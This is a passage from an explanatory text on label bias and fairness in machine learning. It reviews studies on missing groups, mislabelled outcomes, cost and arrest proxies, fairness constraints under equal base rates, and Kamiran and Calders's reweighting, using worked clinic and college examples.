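Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels on five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the group but changed 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative. A positive label is one that tends to benefit the person, such as a high income, a good credit risk or a disease that needs treatment. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

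The main measure was the equal-opportunity gap, which is the true positive rate in the advantaged group minus the rate in the disadvantaged group. The table shows the average gap for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images.

| Data set and disadvantaged group | No change | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
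| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (local violence), non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German (credit risk), people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
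| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin images, people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing the whole group made no statistically significant difference in five of the eight comparisons. In the other three, the gap widened for women in Adult and in the X-rays, and narrowed for unmarried people. Even in Adult, removing 80% of the women raised the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09. This fits the finding by Alloula and colleagues that a group's share of the training data often has little effect on accuracy.

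The last column is almost bound to be extreme, because flipping every positive label leaves no woman in the training data labelled as having a high income, so a model that can recognise women will predict low incomes for them. The 20% column is a better guide to real errors. In that column, the gap rose significantly in four of the eight comparisons, and for women in Adult it rose as much as it did when Ceccon and colleagues removed every woman.

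The gap hardly changed on COMPAS, and they explain this by how easily a model can infer a person's group. They hid group membership from their models, but other features can act as proxies for it. A separate classifier, given one person from each group, could tell which was which at least 93% of the time in Adult, Crime and the X-rays, but less than 70% of the time in COMPAS and Folktables. A model with strong proxies applies the wrong labels to the disadvantaged group alone, but when the proxies are weak the errors spread to everyone, as with the clinic's cough. The flipped labels still did harm on COMPAS, because they also made the model worse at recognising white defendants who would not reoffend.

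Ceccon and colleagues then flipped 20% of the group's positive labels and tested whether training worked better with or without the group. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. The improvement was 0.13 for unmarried people, but in the other five cases it was smaller than the usual variation between runs. So exclusion can be better when labels are wrong, but these results don't show that it usually is. They warn against using the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest that developers with few reliable records from a group should use those records for testing before training.

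Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", but only in the sense that the data are a random sample of the original data set. The original labels may be wrong. Software extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports, and the COMPAS labels depend on whom the police caught. If radiologists had missed more disease in women, a model that missed it too would score higher on the test. The experiments are good evidence about the effect of the errors that the researchers added, because they knew which labels they had changed, but weaker evidence about how the models performed before that. A gap of 0.01 on the X-rays doesn't establish that the model finds disease equally well in women and men.

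### Three problems with labels

People use "label bias" for several problems that need different remedies. One is a mistaken record of the outcome the developer wants to predict, such as the clinic's missed diagnoses or a supervisor's prejudiced rating of an employee's work. In these cases, the developer needs a better measurement of the same outcome.

A label can also be an accurate record of a substitute for the intended outcome. For example, a hospital may know exactly what it spent on each patient and use that figure to represent how ill the patient was. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, argue that nearly all real prediction systems rely on some imperfect substitute. In such cases, the developer needs to measure the intended outcome, or at least check whether the substitute follows it equally closely in every group.

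In other disputes, the record is accurate and describes the intended outcome, but critics think that nobody should base decisions on it. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for those people to repay loans. If a bank wants to predict repayment and its files correctly show who repaid, its labels contain no error. They suggest using a causal model to estimate "an unbiased version of loan repayment". Evidence about employers can inform that estimate, but the estimate describes how people might have repaid in a fairer world, so training on it moves the data towards a normative target. The bank could have good reasons for doing this, but it should expect more defaults than the model predicts, because its borrowers still live with the effects of discrimination.

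### Health costs as a substitute for health needs

The best-known study of a substitute outcome is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of scores were automatically considered for this care. The data covered 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients.

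Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the score where automatic selection began, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. But the algorithm was built to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did that well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Similar costs corresponded to different levels of illness because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

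Reweighting would not have solved this problem. Giving black patients more weight would have trained the algorithm to predict their costs more accurately, and they would still have ranked below equally ill white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained three new models, identical except for the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3% |
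|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict. Their performance differed only moderately, but the share of black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

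The algorithm's maker repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the maker to replace the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted costs. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, with no change to the other inputs or the training method.

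Part of this repair depended on a factual question, whether spending reflected illness equally well in both groups, and the evidence showed that it didn't. Given the algorithm's stated goal of predicting complex health needs, changing the label corrected its accuracy and didn't require anyone to decide what share of the places black patients ought to receive.

The table's three labels correspond to three defensible goals, and the data can't show which one to choose. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable thing to predict, because the programme existed partly to save money. If a health system had openly wanted to find its most expensive patients, cost would have been the right label, and critics would have had to object to the goal itself. The combined index required a further judgement about how much costs should count relative to health.

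Even health need was a substitute for how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. If some very ill patients gain little from a nurse's help, selecting patients by a perfect measure of illness would still give places to the wrong people. Whether the sickest patients benefit most is a factual question that a trial of the programme could test.

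### Arrests as a substitute for offences

US courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release. The scores are meant to predict who will reoffend, but developers usually train them on arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the COMPAS score is an unbiased measure of rearrest but a biased one of reoffending, and blames the people who chose to use rearrest as a substitute for reoffending. The evidence for the claim about rearrest is that defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates regardless of race. Supporting the claim about reoffending requires evidence about crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

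A substitute outcome can make extra information harmful. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. One person from each neighbourhood was arrested twice last year, which suggests four offences in the heavily policed area and eight in the other. Suppose also that people tend to move halfway towards an average of six offences the next year. The person from the heavily policed area then commits five offences and can expect 2.5 arrests, while the other commits seven and can expect 1.75. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will give the higher risk to the person who commits fewer offences, whereas a model that uses only past arrests would rate them equally.

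Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A model predicts offending better without a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, that feature goes with more arrests but fewer offences, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the feature. If arrests differed from offences only by random error, including the feature would generally help. A developer can calculate how neighbourhood relates to arrests but usually has no data on how it relates to offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real arrest records for 25,918 felony cases but had to simulate the later offences, so their results show how the best choice of features depends on assumptions about behaviour, but not which choice was best in that county.

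### Evidence that labels are wrong

A second measurement can reveal label bias if it doesn't share the label's errors. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compared police records with the phone locations of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to receive a citation. A model trained on citations would therefore overstate how much minority drivers speed compared with white drivers. The phone data are strong evidence because the recorded speeds didn't depend on who was driving.

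Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses from diagnoses, which depend on access to doctors just as costs do. So they also checked laboratory results and vital signs, and found that black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. These measurements are harder to attribute to billing or a doctor's opinion, though they exist only for patients who had the tests.

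Researchers can also choose an outcome that leaves officials less discretion. Police can often decide whether to pursue a minor drug offence, but they have less freedom to ignore a serious assault. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites research suggesting that arrests for violent crime may not have a substantial racial bias. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, tested for such bias by comparing US arrests with a national survey of crime victims. Black people made up 36% of those arrested for serious nonfatal violent crimes and 36% of the offenders whom victims described. Hispanic people made up 21% of those arrested but 12% of offenders in incidents that victims had reported to police. Some of that difference may arise because victims don't always know an attacker's ethnicity.

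There can be large local differences even when national shares match. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined almost 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. For robbery the rates were 36% and 19%, and for murder 73% and 67%. Location explained much of the overall difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the recorded offenders in these assaults were black. In and around Nashville, 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 57% of the recorded offenders were black. Within each area, black and white offenders faced similar arrest rates.

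These records omit crimes that nobody reported, and some police agencies may have left out cases that did not end in an arrest. But they show that the direction of label bias can differ between offenses. Citations overstate speeding by minority drivers relative to white drivers, while arrests for robbery in these states seem to understate offending by black people relative to white people. A developer who gave less weight to every arrest of a black person might reduce one error and increase the other. Arrests can also be a poor measure of offending by people of any race. Only about a quarter of the recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a tool trained on arrests would greatly underestimate the risk of another rape.

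An audit checks a sample of the labels directly. The clinic could choose 45 of the 90 supposedly healthy people from B at random and test them for the illness. It would expect about 5 of them to be ill, which implies about 10 missed cases among all 90. It should also test people from A, because doctors who missed the same share of cases in both groups would have a different problem. The test must work equally well in A and B. A second opinion from doctors who overlook the same symptoms could repeat the original mistake. A few research data sets come with both flawed and corrected labels, but most developers have to pay for the corrected set.

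Ceccon and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs only the existing data. Their measure rises when a model separates positive from negative cases less well in the disadvantaged group. It usually rose when they flipped labels, though barely on COMPAS. But it could also rise because outcomes are harder to predict in one group, and Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from real differences between groups. Based on this measure, they describe the Adult data as having considerable label bias by marital status. That result could justify an audit, but it doesn't show that anyone recorded an unmarried person's income wrongly.

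Some methods replace the missing evidence with an assumption. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, choose training examples to match a "fair" distribution in which labels are unrelated to group membership. They describe this distribution as an ideal that doesn't occur in practice. One step of their method discards or copies examples until each group has the number of positive labels expected if group made no difference. This step would change nothing in the clinic's faulty files, because illness already appears to affect 10% of each group. In correct files, it would discard the files of ill people from B until about 11 of the 20 remained.

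## Fairness constraints that improve accuracy and the assumption of equal base rates

Assuming that two groups have the same rate of illness would introduce errors into the clinic's correct files, but it can correct files that are wrong. Fairness requirements usually make a model less accurate on its training data, because they rule out some models, possibly including the one with the fewest errors. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed that when the data misrepresent one group, a fairness requirement can instead lead to the model with the fewest errors in the true population. Their proof depends on the two groups having the same base rate.

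### Graduates missing from the files

Suppose a college wants to predict which applicants would graduate, and trains a model on past students from groups A and B. Blum and Stangl assume that each group has a best possible rule, which uses an applicant's recorded features to class them as strong or weak. The two rules may differ, so the college can't simply learn B's rule from A's records. Three numbers describe the population:

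- r is B's share of the population.
- p is the share of each group that the best rule classes as strong.
- η (eta) is the chance that the rule is wrong about someone, so that a strong applicant doesn't graduate or a weak one does.

Because p and η are the same in both groups, so is the base rate, p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η.

Blum and Stangl then corrupt B's records. Each graduate from B stays in the files with probability β (beta) and otherwise disappears, while everyone else stays. They illustrate the effect with p = 1/2 and η = β = 1/3. With 1,800 students in each group, the expected numbers are:

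| | Strong, graduated | Strong, did not | Weak, graduated | Weak, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the files and in truth | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| B, in truth | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| B, in the files | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 |

In the files, most of B's strong students did not graduate, so a model that simply minimises errors will reject everyone from B. It makes 300 errors on B's records, while the best rule makes 400. But among all 1,800 members of B, rejecting everyone misjudges 900 people, while the best rule misjudges 600.

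### How equal opportunity leads to the best rule

Equal opportunity requires a model to find the same share of graduates in both groups. The best rule finds 600 of A's 900 graduates and 200 of B's 300 recorded graduates, or two-thirds of each. It still meets the requirement because the files lost B's strong and weak graduates at the same rate. A model that rejects everyone from B finds none of B's graduates, so to meet the requirement it would have to reject everyone from A as well. It would then make 1,200 errors in the files, compared with 1,000 for the best rule.

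Blum and Stangl prove that, among models that meet the requirement, the one with the fewest errors in the files always does one of three things: it follows the best rule, rejects everyone or accepts everyone. When the only problem is missing graduates, the best rule wins if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The first half of the condition describes A. Of A's strong applicants, a share 1 − η graduate and a share η do not, so rejecting them all adds 1 − 2η errors per person. The second half repeats the calculation for B's files, where only a share β of the graduates remain. In the college, the second half is negative (2/3 × 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/9), because rejecting B's strong applicants produces fewer errors in the files than accepting them. The condition holds when A's accurate records outweigh B's misleading ones. With η and β both at 1/3, it holds as long as B is less than 75% of the population.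 If B is less than half of the population and η is below 1/3, it holds however few of B's graduates remain in the files.

The method is attractive because the college doesn't need to know how many graduates are missing. However, the result assumes unlimited data and applies only to yes-or-no predictions.

### Which methods recover the best rule

Blum and Stangl also consider files that wrongly list each graduate from B as a dropout with probability ν (nu). If ν is 1/3, B's strong applicants appear as 400 graduates and 500 dropouts, so plain training again produces a rule that rejects everyone from B. Equal opportunity still works, because the best rule accepts 400 of B's 600 recorded graduates, which is again two-thirds.

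A stricter constraint, equalised odds, requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. It rules out the best rule here, which accepts 300 of A's 900 dropouts (33%) but appears to accept 500 of B's 1,200 (42%). B's rate appears higher because some of its listed dropouts in fact graduated.

The college could also reweight the data by counting B's recorded graduates more heavily until B's graduation rate matched A's, much as Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed. If two-thirds of B's graduates are missing from the data, the weight is 3, which restores the true numbers. If a third are mislabelled as dropouts, the weight is 2. B's strong applicants then count as 800 graduates and 500 dropouts, and its weak ones as 400 and 700. As with the clinic's coughing patients, the model makes the right decisions, accepting the strong applicants and rejecting the weak, although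 its probabilities are still wrong (62% instead of 67% for a strong applicant).

| Method | Some of B's positives are missing | Some of B's positives are labelled negative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0 | Yes, if (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0 | Yes, under two similar conditions |
| Equalised odds | Yes, under the same condition | No | No |
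| Reweighting B's positives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Demographic parity fails because training checks it on the corrupted files. It does hold in the true population, where the best rule accepts half of each group. Blum and Stangl give a case in which the best rule is never wrong and half of B's graduates are missing from the files. Of 100 people from B, the files contain 25 graduates and 50 others, so the best rule accepts a third of B's records and half of A's, which violates demographic parity. The fairness requirement therefore makes the model worse, since every strong applicant in the files graduated and plain training would have found the best rule.

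Reweighting fails when two errors cancel out in the recorded graduation rate. Suppose the best rule is never wrong, and 60 of B's 240 members graduated. In the college's files, half of the graduates are listed as dropouts and two-thirds of the real dropouts are missing. That leaves 30 listed graduates and 90 listed dropouts, so the graduation rate is still 25%, the same as A's. The college sees no gap and leaves the weights unchanged. But half of B's strong applicants now appear to be dropouts, and with slightly more mislabelling, plain training would reject them all. Training under equal opportunity still finds the best rule here, because the constraint doesn't depend on the recorded graduation rate.

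### The premise of equal base rates

Each of these successes relies on A and B having the same base rate. Reweighting relies on it openly, because the college takes A's graduation rate as the correct one for B. Equal opportunity relies on it less visibly. In Blum and Stangl's model, the share of a group's graduates that the best rule finds is

p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η]

Suppose η is 1/3 and the best rule classifies half of A as strong but only a fifth of B. The true graduation rates are then 50% and 40%, and the best rule finds 67% of A's graduates but only 33% of B's. That rule violates equal opportunity, even if the college's records are complete and correct. The problem disappears if the features predict graduation perfectly, because the best rule then finds every graduate in both groups. But in that case, plain training would also learn the best rule, even with graduates missing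 from the data.

Blum and Stangl accept that the assumption of equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They point out that earlier proofs of a conflict between accuracy and fairness requirements don't apply under this assumption, because those proofs concern groups whose base rates differ. To show that the assumption is sometimes plausible, they cite research on alleged crimes for which groups have very different arrest rates but similar rates of offending.

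In the clinic, the assumption of equal base rates is false, since 10% of A and 20% of B are ill. Ill members of B entered the files at half the rate of healthy ones, so B appeared to be 11.1% ill. A developer who assumed equal base rates would give B's ill patients a weight of 0.89 to match A's rate, which would move the estimate for B further from the true 20%. If 10% of B had really been ill, the same pattern of entry would have produced a recorded rate of 5.3%, and the developer's weight would have been 2, which is correct.

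Matching B to A improves the estimate for B whenever A's rate is closer to B's true rate than B's recorded rate is, even if the two groups' base rates differ. If 12% of B were ill but only 6.4% were recorded as ill, using A's rate of 10% would reduce the error from 5.6 points to 2. But the clinic needs some evidence about B's true rate to know whether matching helps.

In *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, Diana and Tolbert (2023) replace the premise with such evidence. In their setting, positive examples disappear from several groups at different, unknown rates. They show that a small unbiased sample is enough to estimate those rates and calculate weights for approximating a model's error in the true population. The method also works when people belong to several groups at once, even if there are too many combinations to estimate a rate for each.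 The clinic's follow-up sample would serve the same purpose, without any assumption about A.

Equal base rates aren't sufficient. Blum and Stangl also assume that the features of B's graduates don't affect which of them are missing from the data or mislabeled. If B's strongest graduates were the most likely to be missing, the best rule would appear to find too few of B's graduates, and the equal opportunity constraint would rule it out.

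### Extensions and stress tests

Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. They also allowed the chance of an unexpected outcome to vary from person to person, up to a limit below one-half. Another extension covers any distribution of data, but its benchmark is a model that may decline to predict in doubtful cases. They also studied bias that acts on the data repeatedly, which equal opportunity can undo only for a limited number of rounds. The extensions keep the central premise in some form, assuming either equal base rates or, more directly, that the model to be recovered already meets equal opportunity on the true data.

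Blum and Stangl's result also doesn't cover how much data a developer needs. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the effect of the amount of data using invented data in which B made up 20% of the population and η was 0.4. They deleted varying shares of B's positive examples, trained a small model under equalised odds and measured how often its predictions matched the best rule's on new cases. The match averaged 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 300 examples and 90% of B's positives missing, the predictions matched for only about 64% of people from B. With 3,000 examples, plain training did better than equalised odds when no more than 20% of B's positives were missing.

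These are large data requirements for a model with only seven parameters. Akpinar and colleagues consider it common for a developer to have a small data set with mild under-representation, and a developer in that situation might do better with no fairness requirement.

They then varied the share of A that the best rule accepted, while keeping B's share at 50%. When A's share was 80%, the fairness-constrained model agreed with the best rule on an average of 42% of people from B, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The model had 30,000 examples to learn from, so the failure came from the assumption of equal base rates rather than a lack of data.

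Equalised odds also failed when the labels were noisier in one group than the other, in line with Blum and Stangl's theory. These experiments don't test whether equal opportunity would have worked better with mislabelled graduates. They are also simulations, so they show how sensitive the method is to its assumptions, but not how often real data meet those assumptions.

### "What you see is what you get" and "we're all equal"

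The college can't tell from its files whether B's low graduation rate is real or an artefact of its records. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes this problem using two "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities the college would ideally base its decision on, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space holds what the college can measure, such as the applicant's answers to a survey about perseverance. A model has access only to the observed space, so any claim that its decisions are fair needs an assumption about how the two spaces are related.

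Friedler and colleagues identify two common assumptions. "What you see is what you get" holds that measured differences between people closely match real ones, so two applicants with similar scores have similar ability. "We're all equal" holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution of actual ability, whatever the measurements show. Both could be true if the groups were alike and the measurements were good.

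Each assumption supports a different kind of method. If what you see is what you get, it is fair to treat people with similar scores similarly and unfair to force equal results on groups with different scores. If all groups are equal, giving them similar results, as demographic parity requires, avoids discrimination even when the college doesn't know how its measurements went wrong.

Both assumptions may be false. Suppose an accurate test of ability would give an average of 60 for A and 50 for B, but questions that put B at a disadvantage lower B's average to 40. A college that trusts the scores will treat a 10-point difference as 20 points. A college that forces equal results will treat the difference as zero, and applicants from A will lose places to less able applicants from B. Friedler and colleagues describe a similar case and conclude that both methods discriminate. A better correction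 would add 10 points to B's scores, but the college would need evidence of how far the test understates B's ability.

Evidence that a measurement is faulty doesn't show that the groups are equal. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that some verbal questions on the SAT worked differently for African-American students. This casts doubt on the assumption "what you see is what you get", but it doesn't show what the average scores would be on a better test. Friedler and colleagues point out that structural bias, their term for measurement that distorts the differences between groups, can exist alongside real differences. But they say that people who suspect such bias often assume equality in practice, because nobody can observe the construct space.

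### Equality as a hypothesis and as a moral stance

"We're all equal" also has two meanings. It can mean that the groups are alike in the relevant respect, or that they differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the causes of the difference, such as bad schools, are outside people's control. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same. But the meaning matters a great deal when deciding whether a change to the data corrects accuracy or imposes a value.

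Suppose two colleges have identical files, in which 50% of group A and 25% of group B graduated, and both give B's graduates a weight of 3 to equalise the rates. As in the hiring example, the colleges differ in whether evidence would change the weights. The first college believes that its files have lost many of B's graduates. If it traced a random sample of former students from B and found that 40% had graduated, it would lower the weight to 2, so its reweighting is an accuracy correction.

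The second college accepts that B's graduation rate is lower but blames unequal schooling and doesn't want to hold that against applicants. Tracing former students wouldn't affect its reasons, so its reweighting imposes values. Friedler and colleagues give a similar example of a college that wants to admit people from different social classes at about the same rate.

When equality of base rates is a hypothesis, the evidence for it must concern the outcome in question. Similar rates of one offence in two groups don't establish similar rates of another, and equal illness rates in one city may not hold in the next. The evidence must also be precise. If the first college traced 200 people from B and found that 100 had graduated, the true rate could still plausibly be from 43% to 57%. That would strongly support a large correction to the recorded 25%, but it wouldn't prove that the two groups'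 rates were identical.

The assumption that "what you see is what you get" needs evidence too, because missing people or wrong labels can create a recorded difference between groups. It can also reflect a moral view. For example, a college might decide to reward applicants' achievement at the time of admission, even if some had fewer chances to achieve.

Either college can make mistakes by confusing the two meanings. If the second college forgets that its equal rates express a policy, it may expect half of its students from B to graduate and provide too little tutoring for them. It might also abandon the policy when it learns that B's true rate is 40%, even though the policy never depended on the true rates being equal. If the first college treats its hypothesis as a moral commitment, it may see no need to trace anyone, or may regard the attempt as an insult to B. In the clinic, that attitude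 would leave half of B's ill members uncounted.

Critics make the same mistake if they dismiss every equalising weight as political, because they will then reject the first college's correction even if the tracing shows that B's graduates are missing.

### Separating better proportions from the price of fairness

A fairness requirement can also appear to improve accuracy when only the groups' shares of the training data are wrong, the case Asiaee and Aryan study. The requirement may happen to push the model in the right direction, much as reweighting the groups would.

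To isolate the effect, they define the price of fairness. It is the lowest error that any model can reach in the target population while meeting the requirement, minus the lowest error that any model can reach without it. The price can't be negative, because a requirement only removes options. Comparing a fair model with a plainly trained one then gives

fair model's error − plain model's error = F + price of fairness − M

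F is the fair model's extra error from imperfect training, for example because data were limited. M is the plain model's error minus the lowest error any unrestricted model can reach, and it is large when the training shares are badly wrong. If M exceeds the other two terms combined, the fair model is more accurate, even though the fairness constraint raises the lowest error it can reach.

Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend correcting the shares before measuring the price. They do this with weights partway between the training shares and the target shares:

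B's total weight = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share

This pull towards the training share is called shrinkage, and γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The best γ is larger when a group has few records and smaller when the groups need very different models, because training on the wrong shares then does more harm. A developer can try several values and keep the one with the lowest target-weighted error on records held back from training. A similar calculation for the clinic's estimate of the illness rate gives B a total weight of about 26% with 1,000 records and 15% with 100, although B is 30% of the population.

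The main demonstration used the Adult income data, with women making up 5% of the 1,000 training records but 50% of the target population. Plain training reached 74.8% accuracy, and a model required to meet demographic parity reached 76.2%, so the fairness requirement seemed to add 1.4 points. With the shares of women and men corrected and no fairness requirement, accuracy was 77.5%, which is 1.3 points higher than the fair model's. The apparent gain from fairness therefore came from comparing the fair model with a poor baseline.

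The size of this effect is uncertain. In another test on Adult with 1,000 training records, women made up only 1% of the training data, yet plain training reached 82.3% and shrinkage 82.4%. It is hard to see why plain training did so much worse in the main demonstration, where the mismatch was smaller.

With milder mismatches, correcting the shares made little difference, while demographic parity was costly:

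| Data set | Disadvantaged group's share of the training data | Plain training | Corrected shares | Corrected shares and demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 10% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 78.5% |
| COMPAS, black defendants | 30% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 62.1% |

With a target share of 50% in both cases, demographic parity lowered accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on Adult and 4.5 on COMPAS. Correcting the shares helped more on COMPAS when black defendants made up only 10% of the training data, raising accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%.

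Meeting a fairness requirement can make a model less accurate because it changes the cut-off for a positive prediction. Without the requirement, the most accurate model predicts a positive outcome for anyone whose chance of it exceeds 50%. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) sets out the most accurate models that meet demographic parity or equal opportunity. These models move the cut-off by different amounts for different groups. If the cut-off for one group falls to 40%, the model will predict a positive outcome for people with a 45% chance, and it will be wrong about most of them.

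How to interpret the 4.6-point loss of accuracy depends on whether the target share came from a census or a policy, and Asiaee and Aryan allow both. If a census found that women made up half of the people the model would serve, the model would lose 4.6 points of accuracy in a real population. If a policy set the share at 50%, the loss would be averaged over the mix of people that the policy prefers, and another policy could produce a different loss.

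Asiaee and Aryan also warn against using the loss of accuracy as an argument against fairness requirements, since an institution may decide that equal treatment is worth that loss. Their calculation also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If labels understate the outcomes of a disadvantaged group, a model that appears to lose accuracy may be closer to the truth.

### Tests with two sets of labels

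A few data sets allow researchers to check this directly. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one that contains the actual results of 856 school pupils and other people's guesses of those results. They treated the guesses as biased labels, trained models on them, applied a range of fairness methods and tested the models against both sets of labels.

Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses, which is the usual finding, but the same models were more accurate when tested against the pupils' actual results. The methods that best combined fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results. A developer who had only the guesses would have wrongly concluded that making models fairer reduced their accuracy, and might have chosen the wrong method.

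This is better evidence than a simulation because real people made the errors. It doesn't show that the groups had equal results, because more equal predictions can be closer to the truth than the guesses were even if the groups' results differed. The data set is also small, and Defrance and colleagues expect some bias remains in the actual results. On large census data sets with only one set of labels, they found performance fell as they tightened the fairness requirements.

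Fairness methods don't reliably make models fairer. *FairSelect* (2026), an evaluation that included a real clinical task, found that only a minority of runs with a single method improved the fairness measures. Many made no difference or widened the gaps between groups. Combining methods that act at different stages of training and prediction worked better on average. A developer who adds a fairness requirement hoping to correct biased data therefore needs to check both whether the groups' results became more equal and whether the predictions moved closer to the true outcomes.

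## Weights that encode a goal or a cost

A fairness requirement is visible in a developer's code. Developers can pursue the same goals by weighting training examples, but those weights look just like weights that correct for an unrepresentative sample. Developers can also use weights to express a judgement about which mistakes are worst.

### Making group and outcome independent

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed a set of weights that many developers now use. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in models, includes the method as a way to "ensure fairness before classification". The weight for a person in group g with outcome y is

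weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g, y) is the share of the data with group g and outcome y. P(g) × P(y) is what that share would be if group and outcome were independent, meaning that knowing someone's group would not help predict their outcome. The formula therefore gives an importance weight whose target is a population in which group and outcome are independent.

In Kamiran and Calders's example, an employer accepted four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants, for an overall acceptance rate of 60%. Each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, and each rejected woman gets 0.67. Each accepted man gets 0.75, and the rejected man gets 2. In the weighted data, the employer accepts 60% of each sex.

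Suppose the clinic had complete and correct records of its whole population of 10,000. The same formula would give these results:

| | Real number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 700 | 1.3 | 910 |
| A, healthy | 6,300 | 0.97 | 6,090 |
| B, ill | 600 | 0.65 | 390 |
| B, healthy | 2,400 | 1.09 | 2,610 |

After reweighting, both groups appear to have an illness rate of 13%, although the true rates are 10% and 20%. The weights preserve each group's size and the overall illness rate, so comparing the weighted data with census totals would not reveal a problem.

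A perfect predictor would flag the 700 ill people in A and the 600 in B. If it had to flag 13% of each group instead, it would raise 210 false alarms in A and miss 210 ill people in B, which is 420 mistakes, or 4.2% of the population. Kamiran and Calders proved that this is the smallest possible loss of accuracy for a perfect predictor that must flag the same percentage of each group without changing the total number flagged. The loss equals 2 × A's share of the population × B's share × the gap between the groups' rates of illness, here 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 10%.

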